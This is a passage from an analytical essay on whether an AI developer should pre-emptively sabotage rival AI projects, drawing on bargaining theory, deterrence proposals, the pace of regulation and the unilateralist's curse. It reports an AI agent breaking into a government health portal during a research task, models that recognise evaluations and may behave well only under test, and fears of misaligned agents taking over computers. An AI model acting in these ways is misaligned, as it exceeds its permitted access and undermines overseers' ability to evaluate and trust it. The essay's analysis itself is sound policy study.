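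Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting. A slower decline would therefore be less dangerous. If the declining state still had a 50% chance of winning in the second period, it could hold out for 0.3 of the prize, peace would be worth up to 1.3, and it would not attack.

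The example also assumes that the rising state sets the terms in the second period. If the declining state could make the final offer, it could keep 0.3, since the rising state expects only 0.7 from a war. Peace would again be worth 1.3. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage would presumably set the terms and have little to fear from a war, so the example's harsher assumption seems closer to the AI case.

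Here the rising state is the one about to build superintelligence, and its rival can still damage its data centres this year but may not be able to next year. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms and concludes that they create a significant risk of war shortly before one state builds superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem. The risk exists even if the rival doesn't think the leading state is malicious, and even if dominance isn't attainable, as long as the rival believes it is.

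In Fearon's model, the rising state can avert a preventive attack by giving away some of its new strength. European powers used to do something similar when one that gained territory compensated the others. An AI developer could share its model or its computing power, but then it would lose the lead its plan depends on.

The result is quite sensitive to the losses from fighting. If the declining state's losses from war were 0.5 instead of 0.2, attacking would be worth 0.9 and it would prefer peace. This may be part of why the United States, whose nuclear monopoly was bound to end, never attacked the Soviet Union. Sabotaging a data centre would bring much smaller losses than war, so they would be less of a deterrent.

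### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would accept a rival turning its lead in AI into permanent dominance. A superpower would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger its survival. If every state knows this, the argument goes, none will dare to try. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

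MAIM is less like MAD than the comparison suggests. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAD depends on retaliation, while MAIM mainly depends on stopping a project before it succeeds.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes a ladder of threats in which a state might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting at the bottom gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out how much force it needs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the ladder clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let others see enough of what happens inside them.

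Critics doubt that states could detect a dangerous project in time. MIRI notes that the scheme works only if outsiders can monitor a project's progress and interrupt it at some point before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that training currently needs large, obvious data centres. But he argues that developers have not tried very hard to hide them, and could do so later by giving up some efficiency.

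The threshold for acting is also unclear. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, but there will be no such signal when a commercial AI becomes a threat to China's survival. Mowshowitz thinks MAIM requires something close to common knowledge, with each state believing that superintelligence is coming, that its rivals believe this too, and that they will act. A government that wants to avoid war can easily justify waiting. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly guessing that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

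Even if states agree on a threshold, the available attacks may be too weak or too dangerous. Mowshowitz doubts that sabotage would reliably delay a rival by even a few months, or that the delay would matter much. Human saboteurs will have fewer opportunities as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors, and developers will improve their defences against hacking. Missiles would be more effective, but firing them at a nuclear power's data centres could start a full-scale war. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is also sceptical of the framework.

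Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone adopts the framework, so they might as well make sabotage more predictable. This is a good reason to discuss red lines and move data centres away from cities, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage will deter anyone.

The critics' arguments may reassure a developer planning to move first, because a rival that can't see the project or agree on a threshold can't block it. But Mowshowitz also worries that a rival could make a real threat and the developer might not believe it. The developer would then go ahead, expecting no reaction, and the rival would attack.

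### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing also undermine it. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that other states understand this. If both beliefs are true, China and Russia have a strong reason to stop an American project before it is finished. They might launch a limited attack, hoping that Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

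Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the leader to avoid this danger:

- Its rivals may not have realised how important superintelligence is. But then they aren't racing, and the leader has no need to race either.
- It may be able to mislead them about its progress. This would be very difficult, because they can watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- They may think they can win the race themselves. But then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

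The objection to the first escape is stronger against a national race than against a pre-emptive safety plan. A company might want to stop a careless project whose owners have no interest in world domination and have never thought seriously about superintelligence. Those owners could be dangerous and still be easy to surprise. This scenario was more plausible before AI companies and governments began discussing superintelligence in public.

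Rivals that can steal the leader's work will keep up with it, but security strict enough to stop them makes them more likely to resort to force. Such security may also drive away good researchers, and gathering the whole project in a few protected places makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

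With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. The threshold is this low because winning alone is assumed to be worth so little. If winning alone were worth 9, the threshold would be 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, the state shouldn't hold back however much it trusted its rival. A government that is confident it can control its AI and survive an attack may well put the value that high. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons why it shouldn't, but the calculation can't show which value is right.

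Katzke and Futerman propose verifying a ban on superintelligence projects. States often reject arms control because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. They think this would be less of a problem for superintelligence, because a project would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI. The claim that it would look different seems optimistic, because the strongest AI systems now come from companies that sell them to the public, and a training run meant to produce a better product could look much like one meant to produce superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or learned to do it with far fewer chips.

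### Hiding the project

Secrecy gives rivals less time to react, and the race model suggests that some kinds of ignorance make a race safer. But Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

In Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to make serious concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about 50%, provided that it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence, and the Russians might have compromised if they had known what it knew. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and proof would have helped them prepare for the attack. An AI developer that wanted rivals to give up would face a similar problem, because proving how far ahead it was might require revealing what it could do to them.

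Secrecy also forces rivals to guess how dangerous a project is, and they may guess wrong. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if a rival builds superintelligence and 15 if it sabotages the rival's project successfully. It will attack if it puts the chance of the larger loss above 15%. If the real chance is only 5%, an open project might let the government see that, but if the project is secret, the government might guess 20% and attack unnecessarily.

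But if the true chance is 60%, openness would provoke the attack, so the developer would prefer to hide. Governments can work this out too, so the more reason a dangerous project has to hide, the more suspicious any hidden project looks.

A private company still faces this suspicion even if it keeps its own government out of the plan. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If an American company secretly prepared to attack foreign data centres, Beijing would probably hold Washington responsible, even if Washington knew nothing about it.

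### What a leader could credibly show

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The paper identifies two difficulties. A penalty that would hurt the country today might not hurt it once it dominates the world. Its intentions might also change, either because new people take office or because the same people find that nobody can stop them.

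Spending money wouldn't prove a government's good intentions. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until its AI is ready, so it would spend the same amount. Public promises work somewhat better because breaking them damages a country's reputation, though American voters might not object if their government broke one. But if an aggressive government gains 100 from domination and loses 20 from the damage to its reputation, it will make the promise and then break it.

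Patell and Guest recommend combining several weaker measures that the United States could begin soon. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes. Congress could also insist on being consulted before a first strike. The wording would matter, because an earlier bill covered only operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI might meet neither condition.

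Some of the more speculative proposals would put valuable American assets at risk if the United States attacked an adversary. For example, it could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after an attack, and the United States could prevent this only by attacking the host at the same time. Other proposals include weapons that work only in defence, and systems that automatically disable important American assets after a first strike. These would need sensors that neither side could fool.

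The most convincing assurance would be to make the attack impossible, for instance by building AI that lacks the necessary abilities or always refuses to help. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Adversaries would have to verify it for every system they knew about and rule out secret ones. Even then, an apparently harmless research system might invent a new weapon or help build a successor without the same limits.

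Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest think this is too pessimistic, because adversaries don't need complete trust. Adversaries may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use that advantage against them. In the sabotage example, suppose a government attacks if it puts the combined risk above 15%. If it puts the chances of these three things at 50%, 60% and 60%, the risk is 18% and it attacks. If American assurances lower the last figure to 40%, the risk falls to 12% and it doesn't attack. The assurances may also need to last only until the government catches up.

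This is probably the most practical part of the proposal, but it doesn't help a developer that intends to disable everyone else's AI, because an AI that verifiably refuses to attack foreign computers can't carry out the plan. The developer could promise to destroy only dangerous data centres and otherwise leave other countries alone. But a government that believes its future depends on AI would see losing those data centres as the decline it feared, and would have good reason to act before the developer was ready.

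## Whether institutions are too slow

A developer that could surprise its rivals would still have no reason to attack them if a government could stop the careless ones first. Premise 4 is that institutions will act too late to do this. In the opening example, the two competitors are about four months behind, so a government that heard about the danger today would have about that long to act. It would only have to stop a few known projects, which it might manage even if it needed ten years to make good general rules for AI.

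### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known reason to expect institutions to be late comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge wrote of new technologies that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the harm to society is obvious, the economy has grown around the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that change is also politically difficult by then, because people who have come to benefit from the technology resist controls on it.

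Only half of this dilemma supports acting first. A careless AI project may be impossible to control once its system has escaped or spread. But the developer in the example has already foreseen the harm in enough detail to plan an attack around it. If its executives know enough to justify wrecking their competitors' data centres, a government that saw the same evidence would almost certainly know enough to act.

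Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be mistaken. A pre-emptive strategy goes against this advice because it works by making reversal difficult.

### How long different responses take

Legislation is usually the slowest response. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earliest will start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

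The amendment took only eight months from proposal to law. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban applied about four months later. So European lawmakers can move fairly quickly on a narrow question when most of them agree, though part of this amendment postponed other rules.

The US Congress has passed no comparable law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals under discussion by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

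- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original version on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
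- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt AI work almost immediately. This emergency power matters more for premise 4 than the delay does, because under that premise institutions can't stop a careless project in time.

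Political positions can also change faster than laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. By December, none of the three leading bills would have overridden stronger state laws.

Executive agreements are quicker than laws because no legislature has to pass them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. But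 a voluntary agreement is weakest against a developer planning a secret attack, because that developer could sign it, hire an auditor and still hide the plan.

An order under an existing power can take effect on the day an official issues it. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways by adding a restriction to the company's existing permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Three of the cars had driven into a construction closure, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department announced the ban on 17 November, six days after imposing it (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

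| Response | Start of the count | End of the count | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, earliest postponed high-risk duties | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties start, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU amendment that postponed them | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| SAFE AI Act, most measures | Becomes law, if it ever does | Measures start | 18 months |
| White House Accord, minimum standards | Signing, 29 September 2026 | Deadline, 31 January 2027 | 124 days |
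| White House Accord, outside auditors | Signing, 29 September 2026 | Deadline, 31 December 2026 | 93 days |
| California's freeway ban | Permit changed, 11 November 2026 | In effect, 11 November 2026 | Same day |

The last row makes regulators look somewhat faster than they usually are. California could act in a day because it had spent years building a permit system, and it acted only after earlier corrective measures had failed to keep the cars out of construction zones. With a careless AI project, regulators might not have time to wait for a second failure. Waymo's mistakes also happened on public roads, where police officers and at least one driver with a camera saw them, whereas nobody outside an AI company can see what its unreleased models are doing.

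### The delay in being told

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. It took public and non-public data, though OpenAI later found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

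OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and staff there saw the email during a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and by then had begun to fix it. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

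Australia did not know about the problem for 83 days, then took five days to confirm it after being told. Cutting the five days to one would have made little difference. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Immediate notice in August would have shortened the delay by only 29 days. Most of the delay came before that, because OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agent had done, and companies can't report incidents they haven't found, even when a law requires reporting.

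The government was not especially quick either. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. Fixing one portal was also much easier than deciding how to regulate the company, and the government does not expect to introduce AI safety legislation until 2027.

### How fast AI is improving

Whether 18 months is a long wait depends on how much AI changes in that time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (judged by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes about half the time. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models. Over 18 months, time horizons would grow about sixfold at the older rate and about 35-fold at the newer one.

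*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for more uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, which would change the 35 to between about 26 and 52. The horizons were much less certain, so these figures are better evidence of how quickly AI is improving than of what a particular model can do.

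A second METR calculation suggests a sharper change. OpenAI published data on how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict the company's own unseen code after pretraining alone. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that it fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, it falls as much in just over seven weeks as it used to in a year.

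The steep drop might be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research, and a lot of spare computing power, all at once. That would produce a steep drop without self-improving AI. METR has also noted that two broader capability indices do not show the same break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, so better text prediction doesn't translate directly into better work.

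According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on the company's own capability index had accelerated 1.9-fold since that month. METR thought AI had probably caused much of this but had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Neither has sped up again since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but none on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

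The people who run AI companies have better evidence, but they don't agree either. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet's computers. If he is right, a law passed that day whose measures took effect 18 months later would come at least six months too late.

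Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and said that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if older sources of progress are running out, because AI might then do a growing share of the work while the overall rate stays the same. The lab may also have sped up between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely.

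I would put more weight on the roughly twofold acceleration in several measures than on the sevenfold one in a single company's loss data. Even a twofold acceleration is enough to make an 18-month delay harmful. But for premise 4, the acceleration's size matters less than whether it happens once or keeps compounding, because repeated speed-ups would eventually outpace even a well-prepared government.

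### Acting first or preparing first

People draw opposite conclusions from the slowness of institutions. A supporter of acting first would say that a developer can't wait for institutions that will certainly respond too late. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock would have governments acquire in advance the staff, information and legal powers they might need. Their paper *Radical Optionality* (2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being ready to regulate.

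They argue that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible powers that will survive in court. If it waits until the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. But they oppose writing detailed rules early, because governments predict technology badly. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

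They think their plan would cost AI companies very little and that taxpayers would bear most of the expense. But a government with a standing power to halt AI projects could use it to help a favoured company or punish a critic. A programme that takes years to build would also be too late for the danger Amodei expects in 2027, so a government in that position would need to pass narrow emergency powers first and build the rest later.

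A supporter of acting first could reply that governments have had years to prepare and mostly haven't. In April 2026, Anthropic decided by itself not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it widely. State laws in California and New York require companies to disclose information about their most advanced models but don't let regulators halt them.

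That had partly changed by December. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. But approval before release wouldn't cover a model that its developer never intends to release, such as the one the company in the opening example would use for its attack. Just Security's own proposal, a power to pause models before deployment, has the same gap, since the regulator would act only when a developer wanted to make its model broadly available. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would be much more relevant.

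Preparing also seems the better conclusion because, as Critch pointed out, a pre-emptive strategy needs preparation too. A company that spends years getting ready for an attack could use the same years to ask for an emergency power, so it can't fairly claim in the last month that there was no time to tell anyone.

This argument is weaker if the careless project is abroad. An American official can halt work at a company in California in a day, but an order from the Commerce Department has no force in Beijing. Stopping a foreign project requires the other government's agreement or coercion, and better preparation at home provides neither. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible when the careless developer is in another country whose government doesn't want to stop it. That is also when an attack is most likely to start a war.

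### Delays that developers cause

A developer that cites slow institutions as its reason for acting alone may have helped to slow them. Anthropic let METR assess how much AI was speeding up its research, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders, including most lawmakers, have to take them largely on trust.

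Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a faster way to train AI could help competitors that a government might later want to stop. But this is a reason not to tell the public, and a company could still show officials the evidence in confidence.

Some secrecy is also habit or commercial caution. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the company's loss data would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the explanation and thanks OpenAI for accepting the disadvantage. Within two weeks Anthropic had published its own curve, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). No new law was needed for the companies to publish these numbers, which had been treated as confidential for years.

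Lobbying can delay governments longer than secrecy can, because a weak law may stop legislators from returning to the subject. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make preventing the release of a dangerous model even harder. The month before, Amodei had called on governments to require other leading companies to accept outside evaluators.

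The draft never became law, and Hashim is a critic of it, so blaming Anthropic for Congress's record would be unfair. Just Security attributes the stalled bills to partisanship, disputes over state laws and fear of losing to China, and companies did not create all of those problems. Still, a company that lobbied for weaker emergency powers would have a poor case if it cited the lack of those powers to justify an attack.

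### Which delays can be shortened

The delay before governments are told of an incident looks easiest to shorten. Companies could report serious incidents within days, as many firms already must for data breaches, and name a contact in each government who checks messages often. They could also search their own records more often, which would have helped Australia more than an earlier email. Evaluators stationed inside the company might learn of a plan before it became an incident.

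A legislature can decide in advance who may order a halt, on what evidence and for how long, so that officials only have to establish the facts in an emergency. Shared measurements could supply part of that evidence, although Kaplan warns that pretraining loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not reflect the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a system far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

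Agreement from a divided legislature or a foreign government is much harder to speed up. A crisis can do so, but nobody can safely arrange for one to happen when it is needed.

The time needed to find out whether a new system is dangerous may be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In METR's *Notes*, three researchers who examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests report that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the alignment test looks fake. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Evaluators will need time to build better tests, and the developer needs the results as much as the government does, because without them it can't know that its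 system is safe enough to use.

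## The unilateralist's curse

Premise 5 is that the developer correctly judges that its attack would do good and its system is safe. Even a careful developer could be wrong about this. The risk grows if several developers are able to attack, because only one of them has to decide in favour. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that a group of well-meaning actors will take a step too often if any one of them can take it alone, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

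### How the error grows with the number of actors

Suppose N developers are each considering the same step. Its true value to the world is V*, which nobody knows. Each developer's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the developer takes the step if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x.

If the step is harmful, V* is negative, and a developer correctly holds back when its error is less than −V*, which happens with probability F(−V*). The chance that all N developers hold back is F(−V*)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − F(−V*)^N.

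For example, suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has an 84% chance of holding back. With five developers, all of them hold back about 42% of the time (0.84 to the fifth power), so at least one takes the harmful step about 58% of the time. The table also covers a step twice as harmful, and shows how often the developers would wrongly act if they relied on the average of their estimates.

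| Developers | Somebody acts, V* = −1 | Somebody acts, V* = −2 | Average estimate above zero, V* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 0.08% |

Nobody in this model is selfish, and nobody's judgement leans towards action. The bias comes entirely from letting any one of them decide.

Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. If twenty bidders each estimate what an oil field is worth, the highest bid probably comes from someone who has overestimated it, so the winner tends to pay too much. Unlike the bidders, who each want the oil field for themselves, the actors in this model all want what is best for everyone.

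The last column of the table reflects Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are unrelated, the group's majority or average becomes more reliable as the group grows. But the highest estimate becomes less accurate, averaging about 1.2 above the true value with five developers and about 1.5 with ten. Ten developers who would almost always be right as a committee could therefore be wrong four times out of five if each can act alone.

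### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor in this position should hold back enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The actors can share their evidence and discuss it. This may resolve the disagreement, although well-informed people often still disagree after a long discussion. Sharing evidence can also be impossible if the evidence is dangerous. For example, if scientists accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, they couldn't ask the whole world whether to publish the recipe.

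An actor can also correct its own estimate, much as an experienced bidder bids less than it thinks the oil field is worth. Its decision makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against the step, so it should judge the step on the assumption that all the others, who are about as sensible, think it is a bad idea. In the paper's example, such steps have an average value of zero, and their true values vary as much as the errors in the actors' estimates. Each actor should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four.

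If four developers all use that threshold, the chance that one of them takes a step with a true value of −1 falls from 50% to about 9%. But they also sometimes miss a good step. If the true value is +1, one of them acts 94% of the time, compared with nearly always if they simply trusted their estimates.

Finally, an actor can keep its own opinion but let somebody else decide. Even an arbitrary rule would help, such as letting the tallest person able to act decide, because one judge makes fewer harmful mistakes than the most optimistic of five. A majority vote is better still. With five voters and a true value of −1, a majority wrongly approves the step only about 3% of the time. Actors can also defer to existing laws or set up a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they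 could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines.

### What a secret plan leaves

A developer that depends on surprise can't discuss its plan with the competitors it intends to attack, or with a government that might stop it. It could consult a few trusted advisers, but it would probably choose people who already sympathised, and they would have mostly the same information as the developer.

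Deferring to others is nearly as difficult. A real vote would reveal the plan. The developer could defer to existing law without telling anyone, but breaking into competitors' computers is a crime, so it would have to give up the attack. A state project might have its own government's permission, but the problem would remain between countries, because the government that views such an attack most favourably would be the most likely to allow it.

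Bostrom and colleagues suggest one way for an actor to defer to others without communicating, which is to imagine how a majority would vote. A developer could do this in secret. But people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, and nobody could check the developer's guess.

The result of the imaginary vote also depends on who is included. If only those capable of the attack can vote, this leaves out any developer that thought such attacks were wrong and so never built the means. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this skews the vote towards action. It might be fairer to include everyone the attack would affect, but a company that expected most of the world to approve would have less need for secrecy.

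In practice, the developer has to correct its own judgement. To calculate a threshold for acting, it would have to know how many others could act, how large their errors are and how often such steps turn out well. Nobody has good figures for any of these when the step is using a new kind of AI to attack other companies. The threshold also works much better if everyone uses it. If only one of four developers does, the chance that somebody takes the harmful step falls from 50% to 42%.

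*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* examines what fully rational actors would do in a simpler model. Suppose 15 scientists are each deciding whether to publish the same risky discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist gets a private yes-or-no signal about whether it would be good, and the signal is right 75% of the time. If every scientist who gets a yes publishes, a harmful discovery will be published about 99% of the time.

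A rational scientist who received a yes would notice that the decision matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others are all staying silent because they received a no, publishing is almost certainly a mistake. But if everyone reasons this way, they all stay silent whatever they received, so their silence is no longer evidence that they received a no. A scientist would then have good reason to trust the yes. The reasoning is consistent only if each scientist with a yes publishes with a probability of about 15%.

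That is a large improvement, but the model's formulas still give a 43% chance that somebody publishes a harmful discovery and an 18% chance that everyone suppresses a good one. A majority vote would go wrong about 2% of the time. Self-correction does worse here than in the example with thresholds, partly because scientists can't tell from a yes or no how strong their evidence is.

Some evidence suggests that organisations can correct themselves. The same essay cites research finding that firms bidding in federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse very well. But those firms can learn from losing money when they overbid, while a developer planning a single attack on everyone else's AI has no earlier attempts to learn from.

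### Rotblat, the *Progressive* and Austin's rabbits

Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. They show how well-meaning people make such decisions, though none of them fits the model exactly.

In February 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in Poland, realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to push the idea out of his mind, because he didn't think scientists should work on such weapons. But he worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples. When war broke out in September, he decided that a bomb was necessary to deter Hitler from using one, and began experiments in Liverpool.

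Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944. He soon saw how much work a bomb required and concluded that Germany was unlikely to finish one. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned.

Rotblat was probably not simply the most optimistic of many physicists. The war simultaneously gave them all a new reason to act, so others who had kept quiet might have changed their minds too. His story is better evidence that a careful person can badly overestimate a rival, as a developer might overestimate its competitors. Rotblat also recalled that some colleagues who had joined for the same reason stayed on to see whether their calculations were right. Critch worried about similar pressure on a team that had spent years preparing an attack.

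In the second case, from 1979, the American magazine *The Progressive* wanted to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Only a few governments knew the design (four, according to Bostrom and colleagues), and none had revealed it. The editors thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions it ought to make.

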